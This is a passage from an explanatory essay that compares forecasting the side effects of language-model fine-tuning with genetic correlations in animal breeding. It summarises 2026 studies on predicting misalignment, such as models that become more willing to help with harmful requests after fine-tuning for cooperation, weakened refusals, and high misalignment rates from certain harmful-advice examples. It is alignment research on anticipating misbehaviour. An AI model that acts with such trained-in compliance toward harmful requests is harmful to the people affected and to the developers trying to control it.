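The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close, but the other two missed badly. The preference for New York was forecast to rise, but it fell after fine-tuning on the New York data. It fell even further, to 0.8 percent, after fine-tuning on neutral data, so compared with that control, the New York data did raise the preference slightly.

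Wang and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best result. A developer would have to choose α before knowing the outcome, so even the close forecasts don't show how accurate the method would be in practice. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

Direction also seems easier to forecast than size when developers steer a model instead of training it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that gave the right direction for 68 to 78 percent of the side effects it predicted would be strongest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. For size, the method did worse than ranking behaviors by how much they had moved in other steering experiments. How similar two behaviors sounded in writing barely predicted whether one would affect the other, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10.

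### Forecasts from earlier training runs

Breeders estimate a genetic correlation from records of earlier animals, and developers can similarly use earlier models to forecast side effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase one kind of misbehavior. The final test used models and datasets that were new to the forecaster, and the models were stronger than those it had learned from.

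The researchers scored forecasters by how often they gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehavior increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that simply read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own system scored 0.80. It combined four pieces of information:

- how often this misbehavior had increased in earlier training runs
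- how strongly the dataset pushed toward it, as judged by a language model
- the strongest push toward any of the 16 kinds of misbehavior
- how often the model misbehaved in this way before training

The system relied mainly on the third item, so it was largely detecting datasets that were bad in general. About 22 percent of the test cases showed an increase. Always predicting 22 percent would give an average squared error of about 0.17. The system's error was 0.134, which is a real improvement but leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

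Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. On multiple-choice tests, this usually led to less misbehavior than any other method they compared. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Removing a random half of the data gave the worst multiple-choice results for three of the four models, so having less data can itself change behavior.

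In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a machine-learning equivalent of a table of genetic correlations. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, and measured the effect on the other traits. Typically, the average side effect was about a quarter the size of the main effect. Some side effects were unwelcome; for example, fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests.

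They then compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning. A rank correlation of 1 means that a forecast put all the side effects in the right order, and 0 means that it was no help:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
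| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |

The forecast in the second row uses no information about which trait the researchers were training, so much of what looks like a side effect of one trait is a general effect of fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general changes mostly moved the model back toward its state before its developers trained it as an assistant. A forecasting method may therefore score 0.5 without identifying any link between two particular behaviors.

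Yanagisawa and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained models on outputs from a teacher with no favorite animal. The models' preferences still shifted, in no consistent direction, and the initially strong ones shifted the most. The researchers recommend comparing every result with a run on neutral data. Hunter and colleagues trained neutral models for comparison, but ran each main experiment only once.

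Forecasting is also difficult because examples of the same misbehavior can differ greatly in effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used estimates of each example's influence to select 5 percent of a set of harmful advice. Training on one selection gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, compared with only 20 percent for another. A forecast based on how much flagged material a filter removes would be the same for both selections.

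### What a forecaster has to know in advance

The methods differ in what a developer must already have:

| Method | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| Breeders' formula | Records of both traits in related animals |
| Persona vectors | A description of the trait and access to the model's internal activity |
| Wang and colleagues | Test questions for the behavior, a value for α and access to internal activity |
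| Chen and colleagues | A named kind of misbehavior, test questions and results from earlier training |
| Hunter and colleagues | Measurements of both traits, ideally in another model with the same training |

All of these require someone to name the behavior first. A developer without a test for drunk-driving advice would not have tested a dataset of recipes for it.

Two other methods can at least suggest which behaviors might change. In one, Bhalla and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in a training set and listed the concepts that separated them, without specifying any behavior beforehand. This is how they found the weakened refusals they later tried to repair. The method works for contrasts present in the data, so it would probably miss an effect like that of the recipes.

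Ye and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each dataset and guess up to four side effects, with no options to choose from. One of its guesses fully matched the target behavior for 19 percent of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37 percent. A developer could use such guesses to decide what to test, but a short list of wrong guesses might give false confidence.

### A two-way test for filters

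Breeders can estimate a genetic correlation by running selection in both directions. They select one line on trait A and measure trait B, then select another line on B and measure A. The result is the realized genetic correlation:

r² = (CR_A / R_A)(CR_B / R_B)

R_A is the change in A when the breeder selects on A, and CR_A is the change in A when the breeder selects on B. R_B and CR_B are the corresponding changes in B. By the formula for correlated responses, CR_A / R_A equals r times the ratio of the selection intensities times the ratio of the square roots of the heritabilities. Both ratios are inverted in CR_B / R_B, so they cancel when the two fractions are multiplied, leaving r². The breeder therefore doesn't need to select equally strongly in the two lines.

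A developer could run the same test with three models that share every setting. One trains on the full data, one on data filtered against A, and one on data filtered against B. Suppose the results are as follows, with invented figures:

| | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter against A | -0.40 | -0.10 |
| Filter against B | -0.20 | -0.50 |

Then r² is (0.20 / 0.40) × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.10, and r is about 0.32. The sign of r is positive because each filter lowers both behaviors.

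The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If chance differences between training runs could change the side effect on B by 0.05 either way, r could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.39. A developer would need to train each model several times, and train another set of models after removing the same amount of text at random.

In this example, the filter against A lowers B by 0.25 for each unit of its main effect, while the filter against B lowers A by 0.40. The breeders' theory allows these figures to differ. If it holds exactly, the difference would mean that A has more inherited variation than B, with a standard deviation about 1.26 times as large. With just two behaviors, the theory can fit a wide range of results.

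Some results would contradict the assumption that a single correlation, r, explains both side effects. If the filter against A lowered B but the filter against B raised A, r² would be negative, which is impossible for a correlation. An r above 1 would also be impossible. If one filter had a large side effect and the other had none, r would be zero even though one side effect was real. The developer should therefore report both side effects as well as r.

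Overlapping data could easily cause such a lopsided result. Suppose every threat in a collection is rude, but only a tenth of the rude documents contain threats. A filter against rudeness removes all the threats, while a filter against threats removes a tenth of the rudeness. If a model reproduced its data exactly, the two fractions would be 1 and 0.1, and r would again be 0.32. That figure would come entirely from which documents the filters remove, without any link between how the model learns the two behaviors. To measure such a link, the developer could repeat the test with filters that remove only documents containing threats but no other rudeness, or rudeness but no threats, if enough such documents exist.

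In a related test, Hunter and colleagues used the effect of B on A to forecast the effect of A on B. The rank correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning, which suggests that links between traits are more symmetrical in reinforcement learning. But they didn't divide the side effects by the main effects, so some of the asymmetry could come from some traits being easier to change than others.

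A realized correlation describes two completed experiments. To test whether it can forecast, the developer would have to predict a new result and then train another model. In the invented example, a looser filter that lowers A by only 0.20 should lower B by 0.05. A third behavior, C, allows a stricter check. For each filter, the developer divides the side effect by the main effect, then multiplies three of these ratios, which are for the effect on B of filtering A, on C of filtering B, and on A of filtering C. The three ratios in the opposite direction (on C of filtering A, on B of filtering C, and on A of filtering B) should give the same product, because the theory uses one covariance for each pair of traits, whichever trait the breeder selects.
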